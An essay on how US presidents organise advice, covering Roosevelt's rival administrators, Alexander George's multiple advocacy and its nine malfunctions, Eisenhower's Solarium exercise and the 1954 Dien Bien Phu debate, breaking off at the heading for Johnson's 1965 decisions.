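The best-known rivalry of the New Deal, between Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins, began in 1933. In June Congress voted $3.3 billion for public works, and in July Roosevelt put Ickes, the secretary of the interior, in charge of the Public Works Administration (PWA), which would spend the money on dams, schools and other lasting projects. Ickes feared corruption and examined contracts himself, so the PWA spent slowly. Hopkins, a former social worker who ran the federal relief agency, cared most about getting wages to the unemployed quickly.

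As winter approached, Hopkins proposed that the government hire the unemployed directly. According to Robert Sherwood's *Roosevelt and Hopkins* (1948), Roosevelt estimated aloud that hiring four million people would cost about $400 million, and thought he could take the money from Ickes. On 8 November he moved that sum from the PWA to the Civil Works Administration, a new agency under Hopkins. The left-wing critic Macdonald (1939) wrote that the president's advisers expected the new agency to do what the PWA had "flubbed". By mid-January Hopkins had more than four million people at work. Roosevelt closed the agency in the spring because it cost so much.

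If Ickes had been his only adviser on public works, Roosevelt would have heard good reasons for the delay and had nothing to compare them with. Hopkins gave him an alternative, which Roosevelt tested in the winter of 1933.

In April 1935 Congress voted another $4.88 billion for relief and public works. Roosevelt wanted to employ about 3.5 million people, which left less than $1,400 for each. Heavy construction uses a lot of steel, cement and machinery, so the PWA could rarely provide a year's work for that amount. This favoured Hopkins, but in May Roosevelt divided the programme among three men. Frank Walker took in applications, a committee under Ickes recommended which ones to fund, and Hopkins headed a new Works Progress Administration (WPA) that would track progress. The order also let Hopkins run small projects of his own, and he used this clause to build the largest jobs programme of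 the New Deal.

An encyclopedia article, *Public Works Administration (PWA)*, describes the rivalry between Ickes's PWA and Hopkins's WPA as the most acute of the New Deal's many rivalries and notes that even administrators confused the agencies because their names were so similar. The PWA typically paid 45% of a project's cost and expected the city to find the rest, usually by borrowing, while the WPA paid most of the cost itself. Ickes complained to Roosevelt that Hopkins's people were splitting large projects into small ones to keep them away from the PWA. Hopkins answered that Ickes's projects employed too few people.

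In September Roosevelt heard both men at his home in Hyde Park, New York, and gave Hopkins most of the money. He then took them on a cruise, during which the ship's newspaper announced that their feud had been buried at sea. The feud continued, and in May 1936 Ickes submitted his resignation over the treatment of the PWA. Roosevelt refused it and assured Ickes of his full confidence.

Roosevelt shifted between the two approaches as his needs changed. In 1938, during another recession, he funded both agencies generously. In the spring of 1939 he asked Congress for $1.477 billion for the WPA and nothing for the PWA. Time's *Relief works as well as workers* reported that a few weeks later Ickes appeared before the subcommittee considering the relief bill. An adviser who lost an argument with the president could thus still try to win it in Congress. That July a reorganisation placed both agencies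 under a new Federal Works Agency, which neither Ickes nor Hopkins headed.

Both sides' accusations had some truth. In *Building a New Deal Liberalism*, a review of Jason Scott Smith's history of New Deal public works, Zelizer notes that the PWA's staff was often grossly inefficient and that political interests had influence in the WPA. Each man therefore had a real fault to report in the other's agency and a motive to report it. Roosevelt was probably better informed about the choice between quick jobs and durable buildings than if he had relied on any one administrator.

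But Ickes and Hopkins both wanted the government to spend, and their quarrels would never have exposed that shared bias. Roosevelt had to hear the case against spending from others, such as Henry Morgenthau, his treasury secretary, who wanted to balance the budget.

### Wallace and Jones

The method worked much worse in a wartime dispute between Vice President Henry Wallace and Secretary of Commerce Jesse Jones. Wallace chaired the Board of Economic Warfare, which tried to get foreign rubber, metals and other materials before the enemy did. Jones controlled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender whose subsidiaries bought such materials. In April 1942 Roosevelt gave Wallace's board the power to direct purchases abroad, but Jones's corporation still paid for them.

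Wallace wanted materials quickly, at almost any price, while Jones, a Texas banker, disliked paying more than he had to. A president might well want to hear from both. But neither could act without the other, so each disagreement could delay a purchase until somebody gave in.

Roosevelt knew that his officials' quarrels were reaching the newspapers. In August 1942 he wrote to them that public statements on matters touching several agencies were gravely hampering the government's information work. He added that nobody would propose to suppress honest differences of opinion; he wanted his officials to keep disagreeing, but in private.

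On 29 June 1943 Wallace published a long statement accusing Jones of obstructing the war effort by delaying purchases. Jones called the charges malicious and published a long reply. On 15 July Roosevelt abolished Wallace's board and took the foreign purchasing companies away from Jones. He told them he did not have time in the middle of a war to find out whose account was true. He also warned officials that anyone who took such a dispute to the press should send him a resignation at the same time.

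In September Roosevelt combined the foreign economic agencies under Leo Crowley, an administrator who believed in clear lines of authority. The personal contest between Jones and Wallace lasted longer, and in January 1945 Roosevelt dismissed Jones and gave his cabinet post to Wallace.

Overlapping authority had sent the dispute up to Roosevelt, but too late. He received two detailed, contradictory histories of transactions more than a year old and could not judge between them. In 1935 he could choose between two programmes on the basis of his own priorities, but in 1943 he needed an investigator to establish who had held up which purchase.

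### A staff with "a passion for anonymity"

Besides relying on rivalry, Roosevelt appointed a committee in 1936 under Louis Brownlow, an expert on public administration, to recommend how to manage the growing government. Its *Report of the President's Committee on Administrative Management* (1937) contains the famous sentence "The President needs help." The committee thought that no executive could know the affairs of more than a hundred agencies, and that Roosevelt had to make many decisions on incomplete information.

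Its members proposed strengthening the agencies that helped the president with budgets, planning and personnel, extending the merit system for civil servants, and reforming the government's accounts. They also wanted to regroup the hundred agencies under a few large departments and assign every activity to the appropriate one. That would have removed much of the overlap that competitive staffing depends on.

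Their plan for the White House itself was more modest. The president would get executive assistants, probably no more than six, with "a passion for anonymity". They would collect information from the departments before he made a decision and tell the departments what he had decided. They would issue no orders, make no decisions and never stand between the president and his department heads. An assistant who followed these rules could save the president a good deal of work without becoming a dominant adviser, because the department heads could still go to the president directly.

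Roosevelt embraced the report, but Congress resisted and passed only a weaker reorganisation law in 1939. Roosevelt used the law to create the Executive Office of the President. According to Rowling, it originally held the White House Office, the Bureau of the Budget and three smaller agencies. Roosevelt also got his six assistants, and his order creating their jobs repeated that they must not come between him and the heads of departments.

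The Bureau of the Budget, formerly part of the Treasury, was probably the more important gain. Its civil servants reviewed departments' spending requests and proposed laws, so they could advise the president on a department's claims without competing to run its programmes. *Neutral and Responsive Competence*, a study of the Bureau from 1939 to 1948, describes it as surprisingly responsive to the needs of Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman.

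Roosevelt got the small staff and the expert bureau, but Congress denied him most of the clearly organized departments. He seems not to have minded much, since he created the overlap between Wallace and Jones three years after getting his new staff.

### Competitive, formalistic and collegial presidents

Twenty-four years after Roosevelt created the Executive Office, Neustadt (1963), in *Approaches to Staffing the Presidency*, wrote that events had vindicated Brownlow's main ideas. He also compared Roosevelt's use of his staff with Kennedy's. Both men acted as their own chief of staff and gave their closest aides fixed duties tied to things a president has to do anyway, such as holding press conferences, keeping appointments and sending messages to Congress, rather than subjects such as farming. An aide assigned to one subject soon controls what the president hears about it. Preparing a speech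 instead requires an aide to ask many people about many subjects, and he loses his importance on any one of them when the speech is over.

Roosevelt enjoyed setting his assistants against each other, while Kennedy preferred them to work together and share what they knew. Neustadt had helped to shape Kennedy's arrangement. He wrote Kennedy a memo on Roosevelt's White House, which the JFK Library holds. In his earlier memo, he had recommended avoiding Dwight Eisenhower's kind of chief of staff because Sherman Adams, who held that job, "was a terrible bottleneck". According to American Heritage, Kennedy replaced Eisenhower's formal national security machinery with small temporary task forces under his direct control.

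But Kennedy did not follow the advice about equal power. He gave the Treasury to Douglas Dillon, a Republican, and heard much of the opposing case from Walter Heller, chairman of his Council of Economic Advisers. Heller had the weaker office but still persuaded Kennedy to propose a large tax cut, so regular access to the president may sometimes make up for having less formal power.

In *Managing the White House* (1974), Richard Tanner Johnson turned such contrasts into a general scheme. According to Pfiffner's *Presidential Decision Making* (2005), Johnson called Eisenhower and Nixon formalistic, Roosevelt competitive and Kennedy collegial.

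| Style | How advice reaches the president | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | Staff sift it and send it up through a hierarchy | They remove something he needed to see |
| Competitive | Rivals with overlapping tasks each bring him their own case | He runs out of time to judge, and the rivals wear each other out |
| Collegial | Advisers work on the problem together, with him at the centre | They grow too comfortable with each other to object |

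Real presidencies fit these types only roughly. Roosevelt's Budget Bureau was fairly formal, for example, and Eisenhower said he liked to hear people with different viewpoints debate in front of him. Pfiffner also cites research by Kowert, who argues that some presidents do well with conflicting opinions and others with a smaller, more united set of advisers. Alexander George instead proposed keeping the disagreement but having an official manage it.

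### Was the disorder worth it?

Schlesinger called the overlapping jurisdictions sloppy and admitted that they caused much trouble. He thought they were worth it because they prevented stagnation, let Roosevelt see which subordinates and methods did best, and left the big decisions to him. Schlesinger's critics accuse him of presenting disorder as a virtue. He hoped to write the first "wholly objective" study of the Roosevelt years, but Kopel, in *The Highbrow in American Politics*, doubts that he managed it. First Things' *Our New Deal Nation* places him among the founders of a tradition of history consistently favourable to Roosevelt.

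That last benefit concerns control and is easier to demonstrate than the claim that Roosevelt learned more. When two men fight over a programme, the president gets to decide, but whether he decides better depends on what he learns from the fight, and the 1935 and 1943 cases differ greatly in that respect.

Other critics emphasise waste. William Reeves, in a 1973 article on the PWA, argued that Roosevelt's competitive administration was inefficient and caused delays. Cities had to deal with two agencies, and officials spent time writing memos against each other instead of building. Defenders can point to the winter of 1933, when Roosevelt got four million people into jobs within about ten weeks because he had a second man to turn to. A duplicate agency wastes money when the original works well, but nobody could have been sure in advance which agency would work.

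The strain Roosevelt's methods put on his subordinates is harder to excuse. Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, called him "the poorest administrator I have ever worked under" in his diary in 1943. Ickes suffered repeatedly over slights that Roosevelt could have prevented with a clear order. Schlesinger argues that the looseness attracted bold and imaginative people to government and spurred them to do better work. Ickes stayed at the Interior Department for almost thirteen years, but the people who stayed are weak evidence for Schlesinger's view, because those who could not bear the quarrelling left or never came.

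Setting assistants against each other also took much of Roosevelt's time. He had to remember what he had asked each man to do, notice when two stories did not match, and soothe the loser. Matthew Dickinson gives the best reply to this objection in *Bitter Harvest* (1996), where he argues that presidents acquire staff for the information and expertise they need to predict the results of their bargaining, but must then spend effort managing that staff. Competition reduced this effort because rivals watched each other on Roosevelt's behalf. Dickinson adds that Roosevelt deliberately avoided a large, specialised White House bureaucracy and relied mostly on agencies of civil servants.

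Rivals monitor each other with little effort from the president, but they don't judge disputes. Ickes told Roosevelt when he thought Hopkins was taking his projects, but Roosevelt still had to find out whether this was true. In the dispute between Wallace and Jones, he openly gave up trying to find out who was right.

Roosevelt may not have intended the disorder. Congress and the White House created agencies in a hurry during an emergency, and Roosevelt disliked dismissing people, so he often appointed a second man when he had lost confidence in the first. Later writers, knowing that his presidency had succeeded, could have mistaken these habits for a design. But Schlesinger quotes Roosevelt as saying that a little rivalry is stimulating and keeps people honest, since somebody else in the field knows what they are doing. The arrangement of May 1935 also looks deliberate, because Roosevelt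 had new money, a new law and two years' experience of the feud when he again gave both men a part.

Roosevelt probably gave his assistants overlapping jobs partly by design and partly because he was reluctant to choose. Anyone who wanted to imitate him would have to know the difference. A president who creates overlapping jobs but does not question the people in them will get their quarrels but not the information they could provide.

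### Why later presidents did not copy it

Neustadt thought Roosevelt's methods came from his unusually sharp sense of power, his appetite for it and his confidence that he could use it well. Many politicians would find it unbearable to work as Roosevelt did, but he had an excellent memory, liked talking to all sorts of people and did not mind when his aides were angry with one another.

Roosevelt's method also became impractical as the White House staff grew, because a president can set two assistants against each other and check their stories but cannot do this with hundreds. Hess and Pfiffner write that Roosevelt's forty or so informal aides had become a White House Office of 450 specialists by the twenty-first century. Congress gave Truman a Council of Economic Advisers and a National Security Council, and later presidents added offices for legislation, personnel and legal advice. Other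 people in Washington came to expect these offices, so a president could no longer abolish them. Some presidents tried to do without a chief of staff and soon gave up.

Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson borrowed Roosevelt's informality more than the rivalry among his assistants. The 2002 edition of *Organizing the Presidency* credits Kennedy's version of Roosevelt's model with attracting some superior people and raising the level of debate on civil rights and disarmament. But the Bay of Pigs invasion failed under it. Johnson shared Kennedy's faith in the model and kept most of his advisers, and he took the country deep into the Vietnam War.

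Roosevelt moved away from the method during his third term, when close advisers in the White House began making major policies and taking over department heads' work. Hopkins, who had once competed with Ickes for relief money, lived in the White House for much of the war and handled many of the president's dealings with Churchill and Stalin. In May 1943 Roosevelt gave James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice, broad authority to settle disputes between agencies at home, so that fewer would reach him.

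Rees says in his interview with Reynolds that many people at the time thought only Roosevelt knew what was going on. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, much of what he had learned from his separate sources was lost. Truman, his vice president, had seldom met him privately and did not receive a full briefing on the atomic bomb until nearly two weeks after taking office.

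## Alexander George's multiple advocacy

Roosevelt let his assistants quarrel and then had to judge the quarrels himself. Alexander George of Stanford University wanted presidents to hear the same range of opinion with less disorder. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed that advocates of different policies debate on roughly equal terms before the executive decides. An official called the custodian-manager keeps the debate balanced and does not argue for a policy himself. George proposed giving this job to the president's special assistant for national security affairs, now usually called the national security adviser.

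The executive has three tasks under the scheme. He makes sure that the options worth considering have advocates, compensates for differences in the advocates' resources, and looks for and corrects faults in policymaking before they can affect his choice. George called these faults malfunctions and identified nine of them in American foreign policy. He restated the scheme in his book *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy* (1980).

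### Central analysis and open bargaining

George was partly responding to the system that Richard Nixon set up when he became president in 1969. Nixon's special assistant, Henry Kissinger, ordered the departments to study a question and list the options. Committees under Kissinger reviewed the studies before they went to the president. Kissinger disliked departments bargaining with each other over policy, because a president might then see only their compromise.

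This system had some successes. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George cites the political scientist I. M. Destler's view that such a study helped Nixon decide to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted them, but neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense had been willing to accept the political consequences of recommending a change, so the question had never reached the president.

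George objected that Kissinger's staff sought "pure" options, meaning options without advocates. Nobody defends such an option under questioning or searches for more evidence in its favour. Officials can also rig a list of options by surrounding the one they want with "straw men" that no sensible president would choose. If one staff screens everything the president reads, it can become a dominant adviser even when it tries to be fair. George thought that this tight control might also close the White House to outside opinion and further strengthen the president relative to Congress.

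Another possibility was to let the departments bargain. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that good policy can emerge when many officials adjust to one another's moves with nobody in charge. He called this partisan mutual adjustment, and noted that the participants may never communicate or even know who the others are. George thought this made outcomes depend too much on who had power. He quoted Henry Rowen, an expert on defence analysis, who had observed that an agency's bargaining power need not match its information. A large department with friends in Congress could defeat a small one with better evidence. Lindblom himself had conceded that bargaining in the wrong place "accounts for some of the worst aspects of American government".

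Multiple advocacy combines features of both systems. Departments keep their own views, interests and experts, as they do when they bargain, but a central official makes sure the weaker departments get a proper hearing. George also wanted the executive to have his own competent analytical staff to check the advocates' partisan analyses.

George found some support in an experiment by Joseph Bower (1965), who set up 58 mock budget committees, each with three Harvard business students. Members shared the same goals in some committees and had different goals in others. Conflict helped the committees work on the problem, but severe conflict could stop them from reaching agreement. George suggested that a leader with the power to decide might keep the benefit of conflict and avoid deadlock. This was conjecture, because Bower's committees had no such leader and had to decide unanimously or by majority.

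### Why George doubted devil's advocates

A simpler remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes the argument. George thought this too weak. He cited James Thomson, a former official who described how Lyndon Johnson's government "domesticated" its doubters over Vietnam. Colleagues came to expect a doubter's objections and listened politely, which let them feel they had considered the other side and let the doubter feel he had done his duty.

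A devil's advocate usually lacks the resources of an official who really wants a different policy. He may have no staff to produce figures and no department to support him, and his colleagues have less reason to answer him seriously because they know he is playing a part. He also loses nothing if the president ignores him, whereas an official who wants the policy will come back with new evidence.

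This argument is persuasive when some official actually wants a different policy. When everyone agrees, the president has to choose between an assigned critic and no critic at all. Thirty years later, George and Eric Stern concluded in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* that devil's advocates help somewhat against conformity, though a president will find the arrangement hard to make work.

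### What the scheme needs

George named three conditions for multiple advocacy to work.

1. No advocate has a great advantage over the others in influence, competence, information, analytical help or skill at bargaining and persuasion.
2. The president takes part, so that somebody with authority monitors and regulates the debate.
3. The participants have enough time to argue and to answer each other.

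The first condition covers advisers' influence and analytic support as well as their presence at the meeting. An official gains influence if the president trusts him, if his department will have to carry out the policy, or if he has allies in Congress and the press. Suppose the secretary of defense argues for an invasion with the help of forty analysts, and the only sceptic is a diplomat who first saw the plan that morning. The president would hear both sides, but he would probably learn much more about the case for invading. To correct this, he could postpone the meeting and lend the diplomat some analysts.

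The president acts as a magistrate who listens to the arguments, asks questions and decides. He need not follow the majority. If he stays away, his subordinates are likely to settle the matter by bargaining.

Having enough time is the hardest of these conditions to meet in a crisis. George noted that crises put the most strain on multiple advocacy just when a president most needs a balanced view of his options. In simulation experiments he cited, people under crisis conditions searched for and considered fewer alternatives. Earlier experiments had found that people searched more under moderate stress than under intense stress or none.

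Secrecy can also keep multiple advocacy from working. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane shortly before a summit meeting in Paris. In an undergraduate paper, *A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos*, Wilt (2021) argues that Dwight Eisenhower's handling of the flights violated all three of George's conditions. Only a few officials knew about the programme, and the two CIA men who ran it pressed Eisenhower to approve another flight. The National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, did not learn of the programme until the plane was lost.

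### The nine malfunctions

George identified these malfunctions in cases where a president had to decide whether to make a commitment, intervene or escalate. The table gives an example of each malfunction from these cases.

| Malfunction | Example |
|---|---|
| The president and his advisers agree too readily on the problem and the response | In April 1965 Johnson and his advisers quickly decided to send troops to the Dominican Republic, fearing a second Cuba |
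| Advisers debate in front of the president, but leave out some of the serious possibilities | In late 1964 Johnson's advisers mostly debated how to put military pressure on North Vietnam, and gave little attention to withdrawal |
| An unpopular option has no advocate | In June 1950 nobody advising Harry Truman argued for letting South Korea fall |
| Advisers settle their differences without the president's knowledge and bring him a unanimous recommendation | In 1964 officials pressed Johnson to accept a NATO nuclear fleet as though they all agreed on it |
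| Advisers agree privately that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him | In November 1950 Truman's advisers worried about General Douglas MacArthur's advance in Korea, but did not ask the president to change his orders |
| The president depends on a single channel of information | In April 1965 Johnson relied on the American embassy for news of the Dominican revolt |
| Only the advocates of a plan have evaluated its main assumptions | In 1961 the CIA officials who planned the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba also judged its chances |
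| The president hears an objection but does not ask a qualified group to examine it | In 1961 John F. Kennedy dismissed George Ball's warning that a force sent to Vietnam could grow to 300,000 men |
| The president is impressed by a consensus but does not find out how firm it is or how it arose | In 1961 Kennedy took his advisers' silence about the Bay of Pigs for agreement |

A president can mistake several of these malfunctions for good advice. If his advisers all recommend the same policy, it may be because the evidence is overwhelming or because they struck a bargain the day before. The Duke of Lu had the same problem with his ministers. George's remedy is to find out how the advisers came to agree.

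George used "malfunction" to mean a fault in the process, not a bad result, since a president can succeed by luck after a poor procedure or fail after a good one because of something nobody could have foreseen. But he took most of his malfunctions from decisions that had gone badly, and he did not count how often the same faults appeared before decisions that went well. Relying on one channel of information is obviously risky, but George's cases can't show how risky. He acknowledged that his evidence came from one special class of decisions.

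Historians also disagree about some of the cases. Neustadt wrote that Truman's advisers dreaded Chinese intervention in November 1950 but would not take the problem to him. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, and General Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, later qualified that account. Records of a meeting on 21 November, a few days before the Chinese attacked in force, showed Acheson fairly optimistic about MacArthur's plans. George replied that Chinese troops had disappeared from the battlefield after the first week or so of the month, and that the advisers' alarm had faded as the quiet continued. This is plausible, but it makes the example less clear, because advisers who had grown more hopeful by late November had less to warn Truman about.

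### The custodian-manager's job

The custodian-manager tries to prevent these malfunctions. He compares the advocates' resources and strengthens the weaker advocates. If nobody speaks for an unpopular option, he brings in someone who will, from outside the government if necessary. He opens new channels of information when the president depends on a single channel, and has independent people test the assumptions of an important plan. He also monitors the process for signs of trouble.

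Before the Bay of Pigs, for example, a custodian-manager could have asked the State Department's experts on Cuba whether Cubans were likely to rise against Fidel Castro. The planners had excluded those experts to keep the plan secret. After the invasion failed, Kennedy's special assistant, McGeorge Bundy, set up the White House Situation Room, which received cables directly from the departments. This gave the president another source of information but also drew Bundy's staff deeply into the departments' internal business.

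George wanted the special assistant to give up four other roles, because each would give him a reason to do the custodian's job badly.

- **Policy adviser.** If he has a favourite policy, he gains by weakening the case against it, and the other advocates will stop trusting him to present their views.
- **Public spokesman for existing policies.** Someone who has just defended a policy on television will find it awkward to bring the president evidence that it is failing.
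- **Watchdog of the president's personal power.** He would be tempted to remove options that might cost the president votes or influence before anyone had considered their merits.
- **Implementer of decisions already taken.** He would have a stake in their success, and so a reason to play down signs that they had gone wrong.

Bundy's career shows why George worried about the first of these roles. He tried to keep Johnson's options open, but one critical account says he favoured intervention in the Dominican Republic. He also intervened late in the dispute over the NATO nuclear fleet, when Johnson was questioning its supporters. Some writers regard him as a neutral official protecting the president's choices, and others as an opponent of the fleet who had waited for a good time to object. Johnson needed to hear the objections in either case, but if the supporters thought Bundy had tricked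 them, they would have good reason to bypass him next time.

George's rule is stricter than some later versions of the job. Pfiffner writes that a neutral broker, a similar figure, may give the president his own advice so long as he does not unfairly undercut the other advisers. A president may well want the opinion of the one person who has heard every argument, but the other advisers cannot check what the broker tells the president in private.

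### Robert Cutler and the National Security Council

George's closest model was Robert Cutler, a Boston lawyer and banker who became Eisenhower's special assistant in 1953. Cutler designed much of Eisenhower's National Security Council system and chaired its Planning Board, where department officials prepared policy papers.

1. The board discussed a draft, and its members took it back to their departments for comment.
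2. If they still disagreed, the paper set out the competing versions instead of hiding the dispute.
3. Cutler briefed the president and presented the paper at a Council meeting.
4. The members debated it in front of Eisenhower, who made the decision.
5. A separate Operations Coordinating Board followed up what the departments did about it.

Cutler kept out of the newspapers and mostly avoided arguing for policies of his own. George quoted a former member of the Council's staff, who wrote that Eisenhower's special assistants were "the President's agents in operating the NSC system" and generally not independent sources of power and advice. All but the last of them came to the job without expertise in foreign affairs or defence.

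A Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson complained that the system's papers often hid disagreements in vague language. A department could also accept a harmless sentence in Council and fight about its meaning later. These problems are not unusual in committees, but they show that a chairman can follow a good procedure and still send the president a paper with little for him to decide.

### Solarium, 1953

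Eisenhower's best-known planning exercise fits George's scheme well, though its records were still secret when George published his article. Eisenhower had inherited a policy of containment, which aimed to stop the Soviet Union from expanding. His party had promised something bolder during the 1952 election, and his officials disagreed about whether to keep containment or try to "roll back" Soviet power. He also thought military spending was endangering the economy. After discussing the problem with a few senior officials in the White House solarium in May 1953, he had three teams each prepare the case for a different strategy.

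Eisenhower named Cutler, acting secretary of state Walter Bedell Smith and director of central intelligence Allen Dulles to a working committee to oversee the project. The teams met at the National War College in Washington from 10 June under the cover story of a seminar. Their members were military officers, diplomats, scholars and intelligence officials, and all three teams received the same documents and intelligence estimates.

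| Team | Chairman | Strategy it had to argue |
|---|---|---|
| A | George Kennan, a retired diplomat | Continue containment, rely on allies and political measures, and avoid raising the risk of general war |
| B | Major General James McCormack | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war, with nuclear weapons, if the Soviets crossed it |
| C | Vice Admiral Richard Conolly | Reduce Soviet power and territory by political, covert and military pressure, accepting more risk |

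Kennan was the chief author of containment, but John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had not kept him on, so he no longer had an office from which to defend the policy. Eisenhower did what a custodian-manager would have done and gave containment an able advocate by putting Kennan in charge of Team A.

Each team also had to examine the weaknesses of its own strategy. According to the 1953 *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, the teams presented their work to the Council on 16 July. The members discussed the three oral presentations, according to the State Department's published record of the Council's decisions. Eisenhower then summed up the arguments and asked the teams to combine the best parts of their proposals. The teams resisted because they thought the strategies were too different to merge. The Council's staff instead prepared summaries,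 which the teams' representatives approved, for another meeting on 30 July.

Cutler's Planning Board used the results to write a new policy paper, NSC 162/2, which Eisenhower approved on 30 October. It kept Team A's containment and emphasis on allies, and rejected an aggressive attempt to roll back Soviet power. But it also drew on Team B, relying more heavily than Kennan wished on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, partly because Eisenhower hoped to limit the cost of conventional forces.

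Solarium met George's three conditions unusually well. The teams had similar staff and the same information, Eisenhower listened to them himself, and they had more than a month to work. He also heard the best case for rollback from people assigned to make it, so rollback's supporters could not easily complain that he had never considered it.

However, the exercise was a limited source of new information. All three teams used the same intelligence estimates, so an error in them could have misled every team. The range of options also depended on the people who wrote the instructions. Senior advisers rejected a fourth strategy, in which the United States would give Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war, and no team argued for a policy softer than containment. Since Eisenhower assigned the positions, some advocates were more like well-staffed devil's advocates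 than officials arguing for what they believed.

Eisenhower may also have known roughly what he wanted before the teams began. If so, the debate helped him persuade his officials more than it helped him choose. That would still have been useful, since the people who had to carry out the policy had watched him consider the alternatives, but the exercise would be weaker evidence that multiple advocacy improves a president's judgment.

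### Destler's objections and George's reply

In *Comment*, a response published in the same issue as George's article, Destler (1972) doubted that the custodian-manager would have enough influence. He thought George had defined the job carefully but said very little about how its holder would get the power to do it. A custodian-manager may have to tell the secretary of defense to share his analysts with an opponent, or delay a decision that powerful people want made immediately. Cutler's example did not reassure Destler, because Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than George's custodian would need.

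George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, listed cases in which multiple advocacy appeared to have helped steer presidents away from questionable options: the crises over Indochina in 1954, the Formosa Straits in 1954–55, Quemoy in 1958, Laos in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, and the dispute over the NATO fleet. Cutler was special assistant during the Indochina crisis and most of the Formosa crisis, so a modest official could evidently preside over a real debate. But George's list does not show that the custodian was responsible for the debate. In 1954 the Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, opposed intervention in Indochina on his own initiative, and George thought nobody in that debate had an adequate analysis to rely on.

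Destler also thought that George neglected what happens after a decision. Officials may carry out an order slowly, reinterpret it or ignore it, and much of what a government does does not come from a decision at the top. He quoted Kissinger, who called it "nonsense" to believe that people consistently follow a presidential order, and said he spent considerable time making sure they did. If the custodian-manager may not do this, somebody else must, and Destler preferred a team of senior State Department officials under the secretary of state, who would be close to the president and involved in daily operations.

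In the rejoinder, George complained that Destler had not addressed the costs of Nixon's system, including the severe conflict between the special assistant's roles. This explains why George would not make the custodian-manager responsible for enforcing decisions, but not who should be. Destler's solution has the opposite weakness, since a secretary of state who managed the debate would also be one of its main advocates. Eisenhower's separate board for following up decisions is probably closer to what George needed. In his 1980 book, George partly met the objection by including implementation problems among the things advisers should consider before a decision, and by asking leaders to watch for signs that a policy is failing.

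Debate can also cause political problems for the president. Destler quoted Theodore Sorensen, an aide to Kennedy, who explained that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. If he overrules a cabinet member who has staked his prestige on a policy, he hurts a man he still needs and makes that man less credible to others, so he will be slow to do it. An open debate may make this worse, because the secretary has committed himself in front of his rivals.

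The cases in George's rejoinder suggest that presidents will sometimes accept this drawback. In 1954, for example, Eisenhower did not adopt a proposal by Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to help the French in Indochina with air strikes. George had also recognised in his original article that a decision's quality can conflict with its acceptance by the people who must carry it out, and he thought quality should count heavily when a decision is irreversible. That rule is sensible for decisions about war, but the drawback remains for smaller matters, where a president might reasonably prefer a slightly worse policy that his secretary of state will pursue with energy.

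Destler's objection about influence is the most damaging, because George's answer depends on the president's support. George soon took more interest in what different presidents would tolerate. In 1974 he proposed a study to a government commission on foreign policy, and its deputy director, Fisher Howe, enclosed the proposal with a memo to the intelligence agencies. In it, George argued against imposing one standard system on every executive, and wanted the system's daily working to be monitored instead of relying on periodic reorganisations. The political scientist David Mitchell has since argued similarly that prescribing multiple advocacy means assuming presidents can adapt to a system that may not suit the way they think. If a president dislikes hearing his advisers argue, a custodian-manager can do little to change that, because the manager's only authority comes from the president.

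## How multiple advocacy has fared in decisions on war

Alexander George's scheme needs a president who will listen while his advisers argue. Dwight Eisenhower liked such arguments and Lyndon Johnson did not. Both had to decide whether American forces should fight in Vietnam, and the political scientists Burke and Greenstein compared their decisions in *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), using declassified records and interviews with participants. They divide the 1954 crisis into two stages, in which Eisenhower considered intervening alone and then with allies, and that of 1965 into three, from the first bombing to an open-ended commitment of troops. Schieffer explains in *Advice and dissent*, a review of the book, that they ask how good the advice was, not whether either president chose rightly.

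### Eisenhower and Dien Bien Phu

In March 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting French rule in Indochina, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in northern Vietnam. The United States was already paying most of the cost of France's war. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted American aircraft to bomb the besiegers.

Eisenhower took the proposal seriously. An account quoted by the blog Far Outliers (2025) describes two urgent meetings on one day in early April, after which he told two newspaper executives over lunch that he might send planes from two aircraft carriers, adding, "Of course, if we did, we'd have to deny it forever."

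Several people opposed Radford, for different reasons. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, had commanded in Korea and thought that air strikes would lead to a ground war. His staff estimated that winning would take seven American divisions if the French withdrew, and twelve if China joined in. When Radford polled the other service chiefs, only the head of the Air Force gave him even qualified support. Congressional leaders told Radford and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that they wanted allies, above all Britain, to take part, but the British refused.

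Much of this disagreement reached Eisenhower in the National Security Council. Minutes published by the State Department show that Radford and the budget director both attended one of its meetings during the siege, as did Robert Cutler, who managed the Council's work, and Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence. Dulles read out conclusions from a new estimate of what losing Dien Bien Phu would mean. Officials whose departments would pay for a war could therefore question those who wanted to fight it.

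The argument continued until late April. Harold Stassen, who ran foreign aid, was willing to send ground troops without the British, and Eisenhower argued with him in front of the others. Walter Bedell Smith, the under secretary of state, did not want to abandon a joint effort just because Britain had declined. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the debate, that he told Smith to approach Australia and New Zealand instead. Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May, and the United States did not intervene.

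Ridgway could argue against intervention without persuading Eisenhower that Indochina was unimportant. At a press conference on 7 April, which *Eisenhower for Our Time* discusses, the president had explained its strategic importance by comparing the countries of the region to a row of dominoes. He accepted Radford's view of the stakes but also heard what acting on it would require. Some historians think he had already decided against intervening alone and set conditions that he expected his allies to reject. If so, the debate mattered less to his choice, though it gave him reasons that Radford's supporters found hard to dismiss.

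Eisenhower avoided one war by rejecting the air strikes, but he went on to support the new state of South Vietnam, and Johnson inherited that commitment.

### Johnson's decisions of 1965

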